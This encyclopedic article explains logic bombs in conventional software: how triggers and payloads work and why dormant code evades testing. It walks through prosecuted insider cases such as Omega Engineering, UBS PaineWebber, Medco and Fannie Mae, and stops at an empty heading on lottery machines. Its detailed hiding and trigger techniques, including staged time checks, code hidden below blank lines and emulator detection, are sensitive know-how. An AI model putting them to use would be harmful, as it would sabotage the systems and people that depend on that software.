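# Logic bombs and dormant malicious code in conventional software

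## How a logic bomb works

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in software to cause harm when a set condition is met. The condition might be a date, the closing of an employee's account or a text message from a particular phone. Until then, the software works normally. A logic bomb triggered by a date or time is usually called a time bomb. Insiders (current or former employees or contractors with legitimate access to a system) have planted some logic bombs. Others have reached victims in viruses or in programs that people downloaded or bought.

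Besides causing damage, logic bombs make it harder to judge whether a system is safe. People commonly trust a system because it has run for months without trouble, but a system containing a logic bomb can do the same.

Published definitions of a logic bomb differ little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as code that someone intentionally inserts into software to carry out a malicious function when specified conditions are met. The Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, adds that the code is inserted secretly.

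### Bugs, trial software and backdoors

A logic bomb differs from a bug in the intention of the person who wrote it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) uses "bug" for any security flaw that a programmer introduced inadvertently, and puts logic bombs in a separate class of malicious flaws. Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The Y2K bug, which came from programs that stored the year as two digits, had a date on which things would go wrong, as a time bomb does. *Computer Network Defense Through Radial Wave Functions* (2016) cites a textbook by Goodrich and Tamassia for the view that it was not a logic bomb, because nobody meant any harm. Accidental flaws can also stay dormant for a long time. Landwehr and colleagues note that those that survive testing tend to be in parts of the software that rarely run.

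Like a logic bomb, trial software that stops after thirty days checks a date and then does something the user may not like, but the seller announced it. The distinction is not always this clear. Robillard (2004) reports in *Diffusing a Logic Bomb* that between 1980 and 1985 some developers built in code that destroyed their own product if the customer did not renew the licence. Robillard counts that code as a logic bomb and says the practice has since become illegal.

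Hidden conditional code can also be protective. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) discusses a scheme in which developers plant encrypted conditions in their own app to detect whether someone has altered and repackaged it. Malware writers use the same mechanism, but because the purpose here is defensive, the paper proposes the name "hidden preventive code" instead.

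A backdoor is hidden access or behaviour that an outsider can switch on, usually by sending a secret input. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a cash machine whose programmer has added a clause to the PIN check so that 9999 works with every card. Someone has to type 9999 to use that backdoor, whereas a time bomb goes off without anyone's involvement, and its author may have left the company long before. The two ideas overlap. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, defines a backdoor by four components: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and a state in which someone holds privileges they should not have. The definition allows the system clock as the source of input, so a backdoor can open at a set hour, and a logic bomb can equally have a secret message as its condition. These mixed cases are better classified by their result, since a backdoor gives someone access and a logic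 bomb does harm by itself.

### The parts

Robillard divides a logic bomb into a trigger, the condition that sets off the hidden code, and a payload, what that code then does. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of Android apps, formally defines a trigger as a triplet (*c*, *T*, *Φ*), where *c* is a conditional statement (an "if"), *T* is the set of statements that run only when the condition is true, and *Φ* is the set that run only when it is false. Together, *T* and *Φ* are the guarded code. If the guarded code contains a security-sensitive operation, such as reading the user's location, *Difuzer* calls the whole a hidden sensitive operation. Many legitimate apps contain hidden sensitive operations. One is a logic bomb only if its sensitive operation includes malicious code.

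Payloads range from crude to barely visible. Landwehr and colleagues list crashing the system, deleting files and slowing its responses. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that, after a fixed date, requests a long route from its server instead of the shortest one. The app doesn't crash, and it still gives the soldier a route. Any payload can do only what the account running it is allowed to do, so Robillard advises investigators to look first in the places a suspect could access.

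The code also needs a hiding place. It can sit in the source code, the text that programmers write. Landwehr and colleagues think a careful reader would find most flaws there, but they point out that much software is never read that carefully and that buyers often do not receive the source. Object code, the machine-readable version, is a better hiding place because people can hardly read it.

Finally, something has to keep checking the condition, since code on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. The check may sit in a routine that runs whenever the program starts, or the author may schedule it with cron, the standard tool for timed jobs on Linux, or a similar scheduler. The word "dormant" therefore fits the payload better than the bomb as a whole, because the check may run every day without the condition being met.

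### A harmless example

The following program greets its user. Suppose a programmer installs it on 1 June 2027.

```
each time the program starts:
    read today's date from the system clock
    if the date is 1 March 2030 or later:
        print "Happy birthday, Sam"
    otherwise:
        print "Good morning"
```

The "if" condition is false for 1,004 days. On each of those days, a user who starts the program sees "Good morning". The log, if the program keeps one, records a normal start and a normal greeting. A tester who checks that the program prints "Good morning" gets a pass, even after ten thousand repetitions. If a colleague deleted the check and ran the clean program on a second computer, the two logs would match line for line through the last day of February 2030. A tester who set the clock forward to March 2030 would see the birthday message at once, but would need a reason to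 try that date.

A real program, the "man" command that displays manuals on Unix-like systems, once contained something very similar. In November 2011 its maintainer accepted a joke in honour of an Abba song. Anyone who ran the command at half past midnight without naming a manual page got the extra line "gimme gimme gimme". According to The Next Web's *Some Super Trouper hid an Abba joke in the UNIX man tool* (2017), the joke became public when an administrator asked why automatic tests were failing only at 00:30. In *Bug 1515352*, a report filed with the software company Red Hat that same week, Walker reproduced the effect by setting a computer's clock to 00:29:58 and running the command once a second. The first two runs produced nothing unusual, but the line appeared every time from 00:30:00 onwards.

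The joke had been in the code for six years. It was harmless, so it was not a logic bomb, and nobody had tried hard to hide it. The source code was public, and a comment beside the joke linked to the tweet that had suggested it. *Remove Easter egg entirely* (Forró, 2017), the patch that removed the joke, deletes seven lines, including that comment and a blank line.

### Kinds of trigger

Robillard lists the common triggers and warns that the list is open-ended. Fratantonio and colleagues add location and text messages, and MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds random numbers.

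- A date or time: the system clock reaches a set day or hour.
- An event: an account closes, a name disappears from the personnel database, or a file goes missing.
- A counter: the code keeps its own count, of seconds for instance, so changing the system clock makes no difference.
- A missed reset: the author keeps postponing the date, and one day is no longer there to do it.
- A place: the phone is in a particular location.
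- A secret message: a text arrives from a listed sender, or someone types a particular sequence of keys.
- Chance: a random number comes up.

A logic bomb that goes off unless its author keeps resetting it is tied to that person's job. Robillard describes an employee who sets the payload to run in six months and adds another six months each time the date approaches. The company's computers run normally for as long as it employs that person, which could be decades.

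Samhi and colleagues found an app that reverses the usual arrangement by running its malicious code unless a condition is met. The app compares the device's name with an encrypted word that decodes to "Emulator". An emulator is a simulated phone, which analysts commonly use to test suspicious apps. If the names match, the app closes. Otherwise, the malicious code runs. An analyst who tests the app on an emulator with that name therefore sees no malicious behavior, as the app's author intended.

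### The same outputs until the condition comes true

Call the clean program *P* and the program with the bomb *B*. Let *s* stand for everything the program can read at a given moment: what the user typed, the clock, the files on the disk. Let *c* be the condition and *M* the behaviour of the payload. Then

*B*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) whenever *c*(*s*) is false, and *B*(*s*) = *M*(*s*) whenever *c*(*s*) is true.

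*B* and *P* produce the same outputs whenever *c* is false, so a record of outputs from only those moments cannot show which program was running. A longer record helps only if it includes a moment when *c* is true.

This is a special case of Edward Moore's 1956 theorem that no finite series of experiments on an unknown machine can determine which machine it is. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the proof in terms of a machine's states and the rule that takes it from one state to the next. The rule an observer works out from the record could be the complete rule of a small machine, or part of the rule of a larger machine with states the experiments never reached. Observation can therefore establish that a machine has certain states, but it can't rule out others, such as the birthday message.

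The theorem applies only to a machine whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Anyone who can read the greeting program's source code will spot the birthday message in seconds. Fields stresses that scientists can still build models from observations, but that it is a mistake to treat such a model as complete. How probable the larger machine is in a given case is a separate, statistical question.

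A system's operating history is the record of how it has behaved in real use, offered as evidence of how it will behave. A logic bomb's dormancy period is the time from when the code is planted until it first activates or is discovered, whichever comes first. In the greeting program, this is 1,004 days, provided nobody reads the code. An operating history that falls wholly within the dormancy period will contain no trace of the payload, whether it covers a week or three years.

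A logic bomb can stay unnoticed after it triggers. The "man" joke could appear on any night when someone ran the command without arguments at the right minute, yet the report to Red Hat came six years after the joke was added. The soldier with the long route might never complain. When a payload quietly alters results, the system looks healthy for longer than the dormancy period.

Backups made during the dormancy period also contain the bomb. Robillard points out that restoring one after an attack can set off a time bomb again immediately, because the trigger date has already passed. A bomb with a sixty-day counter may instead restart its count, and the company won't learn that the repair failed until the bomb goes off again two months later.

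### Exceptions

The argument applies only to a program's outputs. A program containing a logic bomb differs from the clean version in other ways, and some of those differences leave traces before the payload runs.

Checking the trigger condition takes time. Reading a clock is too quick for anyone to notice, but querying a database or website may slow the program down or show up in records of network traffic. Planting the code changes files, and an integrity checker, which compares files with a known good copy, will report the change. Robillard also recommends looking for scheduled jobs that nobody recognises and for running processes that are not on an earlier list.

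Hidden code can also contain bugs that produce error messages long before the trigger date. Landwehr and colleagues remark that an intruder without the system's documentation will struggle to alter its source code without changing its visible behaviour. Insiders are less likely to have this difficulty because they may have written the documentation.

Permissions can also reveal a payload. Samhi and colleagues observe that a navigation app, unlike a calculator, has good reason to read a phone's location. But a careful author can choose a payload that fits the app's normal function. Fratantonio and colleagues built their navigation example to make this point. The app already needs the location and the network, so the long route requires no unusual permission or connection.

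MITRE suggests running the program under live testing with a tool that records which lines of code run, then closely inspecting every line that did not. In the greeting program, the tool would flag the line with the birthday message on the first day. In real software it flags much more, because a single Android app may contain hundreds or thousands of conditional statements, according to Samhi and colleagues. Most of the code that a test run misses is there for a legitimate reason.

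## Prosecuted cases in which the code did visible damage

In five American cases that ended in convictions, the victims learned of a logic bomb when it went off. The bombs deleted files, stopped hand-held computers from connecting to head office, and delayed soldiers' pay. Before that, most of the victims had noticed nothing wrong, for periods ranging from a few days to more than five months.

### Omega Engineering, 1996

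Omega Engineering made measuring instruments and control equipment for customers that included NASA and the US Navy. Timothy Lloyd, who worked there for eleven years, installed a network in September 1995 that put the company's files on one central server. These files included the programs that controlled how the factory's machines made each product. The fullest official account is the appeal judge's opinion, *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001). Government witnesses testified that Lloyd alone maintained the network and made its backups, and that nobody supervised this work.

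Managers had moved Lloyd out of a supervisor's post in May 1995, and witnesses described him shoving colleagues in the hallways. In late June 1996 the plant manager, Jim Ferguson, decided to fire him. Ferguson worried that nobody else could get into the server, so he asked Lloyd to give three people access, but Lloyd never did. Around the same time, according to government witnesses, Lloyd told staff to keep their files on the server and to stop making their own backups. Omega dismissed him on 10 July, and he left the building under escort.

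Three weeks later, on the morning of 31 July, a worker logged on to the server. *The Omega Files* (2000), Computerworld's reconstruction of the case, describes an on-screen message about a repair to part of the operating system, followed by a crash. About 1,200 programs were gone. Ferguson found the company's backup tapes missing from their filing cabinet. According to trial testimony, Lloyd had taken them on 1 July. Ferguson then checked the individual workstations, which should have held copies of many of the programs, but found none. To keep the factory running, he had the machines repeat the jobs they had loaded the day before, even where Omega had already filled the orders.

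Omega lost more than $10 million. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* adds $2 million for reprogramming and, eventually, 80 layoffs.

The local programmers Omega hired could not recover the files. On this kind of server, an ordinary delete command moved a file to a folder from which an expert could still retrieve it, but a second command, a purge, had also wiped the record of where each file lay. The contents remained on the disk in fragments that nobody could reassemble. Omega turned to Ontrack, a data-recovery firm, and reported the crash to the US Secret Service. In August, agents searched Lloyd's home and seized about 700 items, including twelve hard drives and two of Omega's backup tapes. Someone had erased both tapes by reformatting them the day before Ferguson came to the house to ask for them.

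Greg Olson of Ontrack searched a copy of the server's disk for common deletion commands and pieced together six lines. They included a date, 30 July 1996, and a login to an account called 12345, which had full rights over the server and no password. The fifth line referred to everything on the server and included a switch that answers "yes" in advance to any prompt. The lines also contained the purge command and the name of a program, FIX.EXE, that isn't part of the server's operating system.

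To find out what FIX.EXE did, Olson extracted 670 programs from the disk and tested each of them. One turned out to be DELTREE, a standard Microsoft tool for deleting whole folders, with a single alteration. As it worked, it printed "fixing" where the original prints "deleting". This explained the message that the worker had seen on 31 July. (Sloviter gives the string of commands a different name, FUSE.EXE, but describes the same altered tool.)

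### The Omega clock test

Olson then set up an exact copy of the server with one workstation attached, and logged on with its clock set to different dates. Nothing unusual happened on 1 January 1996, 30 April or 30 July, the date in the code. When he set the clock to 31 July and logged on again, the server deleted everything on it while the screen displayed a repair message.

The time bomb was complete and working at all four logins, yet the result for 30 July was as clean as the one for 1 January. There was no gradual decline for a careful administrator to notice as the trigger date approached.

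Olson knew which dates to try because he had read one of them in the recovered code. But according to Sloviter, a login on any date after 30 July would have set the bomb off, so a test with the clock set a year ahead would also have exposed it, though nobody at Omega had a reason to run one.

The U.S. Department of Justice put the deletion on 30 July when it announced the conviction, whereas Sloviter and Computerworld put it on 31 July. The test supports 31 July, because a login on 30 July did no harm on the copy.

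Besides the six lines, Olson found three similar sets of commands, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996. One of them named a test folder where the final version named the whole server. The May version matched the final one exactly. Prosecutors argued that these were rehearsals. The whole factory depended on the server, but according to the Justice Department, the rehearsals worked, Lloyd restored the data afterwards and the company never knew.

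Lloyd's time cards supported this account. The Justice Department's announcement says he stayed late on those three evenings, while Sloviter wrote that he stayed late on those days or just days earlier. Sloviter's looser version is probably accurate, since 21 April 1996 was a Sunday.

Olson testified that Lloyd had planted the bomb before the first rehearsal on 21 February. From that rehearsal to the crash, the server ran for 161 days without its users seeing any sign of the code. Strictly speaking, dormancy ended at the first rehearsal, when the payload first ran, but only the person running it could have known. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former chief computer network program designer arraigned* (1998) puts the deletion 20 days after Lloyd's dismissal.

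### Lloyd's defence and the verdict

Lloyd's lawyer argued that the deletion could have been an accident or the work of another employee. The lawyer said Lloyd couldn't reach the server after 10 July and had no motive before then, because the dismissal came without warning. Nine former employees testified that they had never had trouble with him. Ferguson had given Lloyd a glowing reference for a job at W. L. Gore, but told the jury that the reference was nothing but lies.

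The point about access after 10 July is weak, because the author of a time bomb needs no access on the day it goes off. The defence had a stronger argument that someone else could have planted it. The prosecution argued that only Lloyd had full rights over the server, but one of its own witnesses, a programmer who had tried to recover the files, conceded that at least seven employees had them. A man who had helped Lloyd install the network said that anyone who logged on had full rights. Olson himself had thought it odd that most user accounts had them.

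Olson found the same commands on a hard drive from Lloyd's home. The drive also held Lloyd's personal letters and chequebook software. Sloviter lists the discovery of the commands among the evidence the defence left unchallenged, along with the rehearsals and a remark Lloyd made on the day of the crash, when he told someone at W. L. Gore that everybody's job at Omega was in jeopardy.

In May 2000, after three days of deliberation, the jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. Three days later, a juror contacted the court. During a weekend break in deliberations, she had seen a television report about the Love Bug, a virus that had spread around the world by e-mail, and it had made her think Lloyd could have set off the bomb remotely. The trial judge set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial, but the appeal court reinstated the conviction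 in October 2001. Sloviter reasoned that a story about a remote attack would not have swayed an average juror, because nobody at the trial had argued that Lloyd attacked the server remotely.

Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* reports that Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to pay more than $2 million in restitution. After the trial, he told a reporter there was "no way in the world" he had done it.

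### UBS PaineWebber, 2002

Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in New Jersey who could access the whole network from the office and from home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006), he had expected a $50,000 bonus but got $32,500. He resigned on 22 February 2002.

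The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002) reports that the indictment alleged Duronio built the logic bomb between about November 2001 and February 2002. Mike Worman, an investigator who reviewed the code and the evidence, writes in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that Duronio distributed the copies on a single night just before New Year, while most of the technical staff were on holiday.

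The trigger was more elaborate than Lloyd's. The prosecution's expert witness, Keith Jones, later explained it at a security conference in a talk with Rohyt Belani. As Belani and Jones (2007), in *Smoke ‘em Out*, set it out, the program worked through four checks and waited whenever one of them failed:

- Is the month March, April or May? If not, wait ten days.
- Is it Monday? If not, wait one day.
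- Is it 9:00 a.m. or later? If not, wait one hour.
- Is it 9:30 a.m. or later? If not, wait one minute.

When all four conditions held, the program deleted every file on the machine. Share trading in New York opens at 9:30 a.m., and the first Monday of March 2002 was March 4. In January, the program was waiting ten days at a time and using almost no computing power.

The script that distributed the bomb started it twice on each machine, once immediately and once through a job scheduled for 9:30 a.m. on Friday 1 March. A copy that started then and waited one day after each failed check would check again at 9:30 on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and on Monday every condition was true. Duronio probably used the scheduled start to get so many machines to begin deleting at the same minute.

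Duronio named the program's trigger "rpc.logd", which looks like the name of an ordinary background service. The payload was a copy of "rm", the standard Unix command for deleting files, renamed "mrm". A few lines added to an existing startup file relaunched the trigger after every restart.

The machines ran normally for about nine weeks if Worman's date for the planting is right, though the indictment's dates allow for up to about four months. Then, at 9:30 a.m. on 4 March, more than 1,000 of the company's roughly 1,500 networked branch computers began deleting their files. UBS spent $3,146,289 on the clean-up. Worman writes that the company had to trade with pen and paper for more than a day.

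Worman gives higher numbers than the prosecutors, who put the figure at just over 1,000 computers. He describes several thousand copies of the bomb and an administrator with full access to 2,000 critical systems. Part of the gap may come from Worman counting copies and the prosecutors counting computers, since the script placed the trigger on each machine under two names. The prosecutors' figure is safer, because Worman also says Duronio resigned a few months before the attack, while the Justice Department says he resigned ten days before.

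Duronio had also bet that the damage would lower the share price of UBS, the parent company. On the day he resigned, he walked from the office to his broker and began buying put options on UBS shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market price falls. Duronio bought 318 contracts for $21,762, all due to expire on 15 March, and placed the last order on 1 March. The share price held steady and he lost the whole sum, which the 2006 announcement gives as $23,000.

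Investigators traced the attack by matching several sets of logs. Records from Duronio's internet provider tied an internet address to his home. UBS's records showed someone at that address connecting to the company's network under his username, and the server logs showed what that user did next. The files survived on backup tapes, more than 70 of them from the branch servers alone. Investigators also found the trigger on two of Duronio's home computers and a printout of the code on his bedroom dresser.

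The defence blamed a co-worker. It also objected that UBS had destroyed the hard drives of a former colleague of Duronio's, which might have held evidence in his favour. In *USA v. Duronio*, McKee (2009) rejected the appeal, agreeing with the trial judge that UBS had acted independently of the government and that the defence had shown no bad faith. The missing drives are a gap in the record, but they would not have explained how the trigger came to be on two computers in Duronio's house.

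In July 2006 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud but acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. (McKee's opinion mistakenly lists the convictions as mail fraud and computer fraud.) The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution.

### Lance, 1998

John Sullivan wrote software for Lance, a snack-food company whose sales representatives used hand-held computers to communicate with headquarters. New managers arrived about a year after he joined, and he fell out with them. According to the Fourth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), he added code that would disable the communication function, then quit in June 1998 without telling anyone about the code.

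Sullivan put the code into Lance's central system, knowing that unless somebody caught it there, it would reach the sales force's hand-held computers with the rest of the program. The judges did not record what triggered the bomb, which went off about four months after he left. The hand-helds had therefore worked normally for at least that long after he planted it. When it went off, 824 of them lost contact with headquarters.

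Lance's repair cost much less than Omega's. The company spent $17,370 on memory cards that removed the code, sent them to its representatives, and had everything working again within a few days.

Sullivan confessed when the FBI confronted him in October 1998. Agents also found a copy of the logic bomb on his home computer, along with a web page he had written under the name "Dr. Crime". On it he wrote that he had been accused of computer crimes, perhaps falsely, and that he would never admit to one.

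The only real dispute at trial was about intent. Sullivan said he had planted the code as a harmless test. This was possible, since programmers do leave test code behind, and carelessness could have produced the same lines. The judges were not persuaded. He had written the web page complaining about Lance's management during the months when a single phone call to the company could have prevented most of the harm. The appeal court upheld the conviction.

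### US Army Reserve, 2014

In 2012 Mittesh Das, a contractor, took over lead responsibility for the software that handled pay, transfers and promotions for nearly 200,000 US Army reservists. The Army later put the contract out to bid again, and another company won it, with a handover on 24 November 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program*, Das inserted malicious code in the last days before the handover, and it began to take effect the day after the handover.

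According to the indictment, as Lilley (2016) reported for the Army Times, the code was planted between 21 and 23 November. The system therefore ran normally for only two to four days afterwards. A new contractor took over during that time and had been in charge for one day when the problems began.

The payload also acted more slowly than Lloyd's or Duronio's. The Justice Department describes it as progressively destructive, and the Army at first saw a set of unusual faults. In mid-December the Army Times still attributed the trouble to a "glitch". By then soldiers were being paid an average of 17 days late, according to The Washington Times (2016). Staff had to enter the pay data by hand for some of the soldiers who attended their monthly drill.

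Technicians found suspicious code during routine troubleshooting of the faults and reported it to the Army's criminal investigators. Removing the code, restoring the data and searching the rest of the system for similar code cost about $2.6 million in labour. Much of that work would have been necessary even if Das had planted very little, because the Army could no longer trust any part of the program.

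A jury convicted Das in September 2017. The judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and ordered him to pay $1.5 million in restitution.

### Eaton, 2019

In 2007 Davis Lu joined a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, as a software developer. The Justice Department does not name the company, but press reports have identified it as Eaton, which makes power-management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them.

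Lu wrote several pieces of malicious code, but only one was a logic bomb in the full sense. One program kept starting new tasks without ending old ones until the server ran out of capacity and crashed. Another deleted colleagues' profile files. The logic bomb was a "kill switch" that checked whether Lu's account was still active in Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their list of users. If the account was not active, the code locked everyone out. Lu named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

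A tester would have had to disable Lu's account on a copy of the system to expose this trigger, and would have needed some reason to pick that account out of thousands. Setting a clock forward, as Olson did, would not have worked. On the real system, the check returned "yes" every time for as long as Lu kept his job.

The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* and *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* both report that the company terminated Lu that day. A third announcement, which explains the code's name, reports that the company placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Leave is more likely, since all three report that he was employed until October 2019. The trigger was the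 same either way because it depended on Lu's account, not his employment contract.

It is harder to say how long the system ran normally. The Justice Department says Lu had introduced malicious code by 4 August 2019. If the kill switch was in place by then, it lay dormant for at least 36 days. But the company's systems were not running normally during that time, because Lu's other code crashed its servers on 4 August.

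The company investigated that crash itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, it discovered the unauthorised code that was overloading a server, and then the code that deleted profiles. The order of events in the indictment suggests that it asked for Lu's laptop as a result. If so, people who were looking for Lu's sabotage, and had already found some of it, still set off the kill switch by disabling his account. Tracing the crashes had not exposed the kill switch because it had not yet caused any.

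To hide what he had done, Lu deleted encrypted data from his laptop on the day he had to hand it in, and ran a command that kept forensic software from recovering it. But the code on the company's servers survived, with his initials in its name, as did his internet searches, including some on how to hide processes and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and that August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

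### From the damage to the author

In all five cases the victims noticed the damage, but they could seldom tell from it what the cause was. Omega's users saw a message about a repair, and reservists heard about a glitch. Four years later, Lloyd's lawyer could still tell a jury that computers simply crash sometimes. Showing that the damage was deliberate required the code itself.

Investigators usually got the code from a copy that its author had failed to destroy. Lloyd erased the backup tapes but left the commands on a drive in his house. Duronio's bomb deleted the files on more than 1,000 computers, but the company's backup tapes preserved them. A backup that contains a logic bomb is dangerous to restore, as Robillard warns, but it may also be the best evidence of who wrote the bomb. The Das case was the exception because the Army's technicians found the code in the running system.

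The law prosecutors used against these men also affects which cases come to court. When Lloyd and Sullivan stood trial, the federal statute required a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Sullivan's lawyers argued that the government had not met this requirement because it had not shown when Lance paid for its memory cards. Omega could count its missing programs and Lance could produce a bill, but a company whose software had been giving slightly worse answers for a year would have to notice the problem and then estimate the loss in dollars.

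## Prosecuted cases in which the code itself raised no alarm

In six other American prosecutions, no obvious damage led anyone to the hidden code. Programmers came across four of the bombs before they did any harm, although one of the four is only alleged. The other two went off repeatedly, but people mistook the results for ordinary faults or the luck of a lottery draw.

### General Dynamics, 1991

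Michael Lauffenburger was a programmer in San Diego for General Dynamics, the defence contractor that built the Atlas rocket. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Programmer Held in Alleged Sabotage Plot*, investigators alleged that he wrote a program called "Cleanup" in March 1991, four days before he resigned. He timed it to start at 6 p.m. on Friday 24 May, just before a holiday weekend. It would have destroyed a database of rocket components and a set of programs for answering administrative requests from the government, and then deleted itself.

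Investigators believed that Lauffenburger wanted the company to hire him back, at a much higher rate, to repair the damage. The program's self-deletion would have helped, because staff returning from the long weekend would have found the database missing and no program left to show the cause.

Another programmer accidentally found Cleanup and reported it. The Los Angeles Times dates the discovery to April, while an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes, *Man sentenced for setting up computer virus* (1992), dates it to early May. Either way, the program had been in place for at most two months and was at least two weeks from running. A prosecutor estimated that it could have done more than $100,000 in damage.

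Lauffenburger pleaded guilty to one count of attempted computer tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Saboteur Pleads Guilty* (November 1991). He was fined $5,000 and sentenced to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

### Medco, 2003 to 2005

Medco Health Solutions managed prescription benefits for health insurance plans. Its roughly 70 servers handled billing and payroll, and held a database that pharmacists used to check, before dispensing a drug, whether it conflicted with anything else the patient was taking. Yung-Hsun Lin was one of the servers' administrators.

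In September 2003 Lin and his colleagues were e-mailing each other about expected layoffs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2006), he wrote to someone on 2 October that he was not sure he would keep his job. The next day he altered several scripts, short programs administrators use for routine tasks, so that together they would delete almost everything on the servers. He set them to run on 23 April 2004, his birthday.

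Medco laid off four administrators on 6 October but not Lin, who left the bomb in place. In November he edited its trigger code without changing the date it was set to go off.

On 23 April 2004, 203 days after Lin planted it, the bomb triggered, but an error in its code kept it from deleting anything. Five months later Lin corrected the error and set the bomb for his next birthday.

The trigger date had passed, and Medco's servers still looked healthy. Someone who knew the date in advance could have watched them all day and concluded that there was no bomb. A clock test like Greg Olson's at Omega would probably have missed it too, because Lin's error would also have kept the bomb from going off during the test. The error saved the data but kept the bomb hidden, and Lin fixed it in September in no more than three days.

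On 1 January 2005 another administrator found the code while investigating a system error. It had been on the servers for 456 days and was due to run in another 112. Lin had disguised it inside other scripts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting “Logic Bomb”* (2008). Neither that announcement nor the indictment connects the system error with the bomb, so the administrator may have found the code by chance.

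When the FBI arrested Lin nearly two years later, prosecutors warned that the bomb could have endangered patients as well as costing money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer “Logic Bomb”* (2006) credits Medco with detecting it in time, which is true but generous, since the company had already missed it once. Lin pleaded guilty. The judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay $81,200 in restitution. (The sentencing announcement dates the planting to 2 October. The indictment's 3 October is more likely, because it gives the e-mail and the planting separate dates.)

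### Fannie Mae, 2008

Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contract engineer at the mortgage company Fannie Mae in Maryland. In October 2008 he changed some server settings without his supervisor's permission, and the company dismissed him for it at about 1 p.m. on the 24th. The procurement department controlled contractors' access to the network, and *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (Prince, 2009) reports that it did not cut off Makwana's access until late that evening.

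According to an FBI affidavit quoted in Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb*, someone using Makwana's user ID and company laptop logged in to a development server at 2:53 p.m. and gained full rights over it. The malicious code was added to a legitimate script that ran every day at 9 a.m. to check the servers' connections to their storage. It sat at the bottom, below about a page of blank lines. Blank lines don't affect how a script runs, but a person scrolling through it would probably take them for the end of the file.

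The bomb was set for 31 January 2009, when it would have spread across the company's roughly 4,000 servers and destroyed their data. Until then, the script would have kept checking the storage connections each morning as usual. A senior engineer found the code five days after it was planted, by accident according to the affidavit.

Luck mattered a lot here, but the hiding place was also risky, because engineers have reason to open a script that runs daily. Another engineer might have scrolled down far enough to see the code in the 94 days that were left.

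The server's log and the laptop led investigators to Makwana. A jury convicted him in October 2010. He was sentenced to 41 months in prison, according to the prosecutors' announcement reproduced in Dissent (2010), *(follow-up) Fired Fannie Mae contractor sentenced to 41 mos*.

### Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, 2000

In February 2000 a grand jury indicted Tony Xiaotong Yu, who had worked as a programmer and securities trader at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell. Yu had allegedly planted a logic bomb there in 1996 and set it to trigger on 20 July 2000. Other programmers at the bank found the code before that date, and removing it and cleaning up allegedly took several months.

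If those dates are right, the bomb had a delay of at least three and a half years, much longer than Lin's or Makwana's. But the dates are allegations in an indictment, which carry less weight than Lin's guilty plea or the jury's verdict on Makwana.

### Siemens, 2014 to 2016

Lauffenburger apparently hoped to cause a fault and then earn money by repairing it. David Tinley did this for about two years. He was a contractor for Siemens in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, where he built custom automated spreadsheets for managing orders of electrical equipment (Harton, 2019, *Siemens Contract Programmer Faces Prison for Planting “Logic Bombs”*).

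Tinley put logic bombs in these programs to make them malfunction after a certain date. *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs into Programs* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) explains that Siemens did not know the cause and called Tinley in to fix the faults. *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in ‘logic bomb’ case* (Signorini, 2019) reports that the faults appeared about every three months, which would mean about eight between 2014 and May 2016.

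Siemens noticed the failures, but a fault every few months is not unusual in a custom-built spreadsheet, and Tinley could always repair it. To do so, he only had to change a date in the code to a later one. Siemens did not learn the cause because only Tinley, who had written the code, examined it.

The arrangement ended when Tinley was out of town and had to give Siemens the administrative password to his software. Others could then open the files, and they found the logic bombs.

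Tinley's lawyer said his client had added the code to display messages when employees used the programs incorrectly. That might explain messages, but not faults that depended on the date. Tinley pleaded guilty to intentional damage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), the judge sentenced him to six months in prison and a $7,500 fine. He also paid Siemens $42,000 for a full review of its systems. The company, like the Army after Das's sabotage, had to check far more code than the part it knew was bad.

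### The lottery machines, 2005 to 2013

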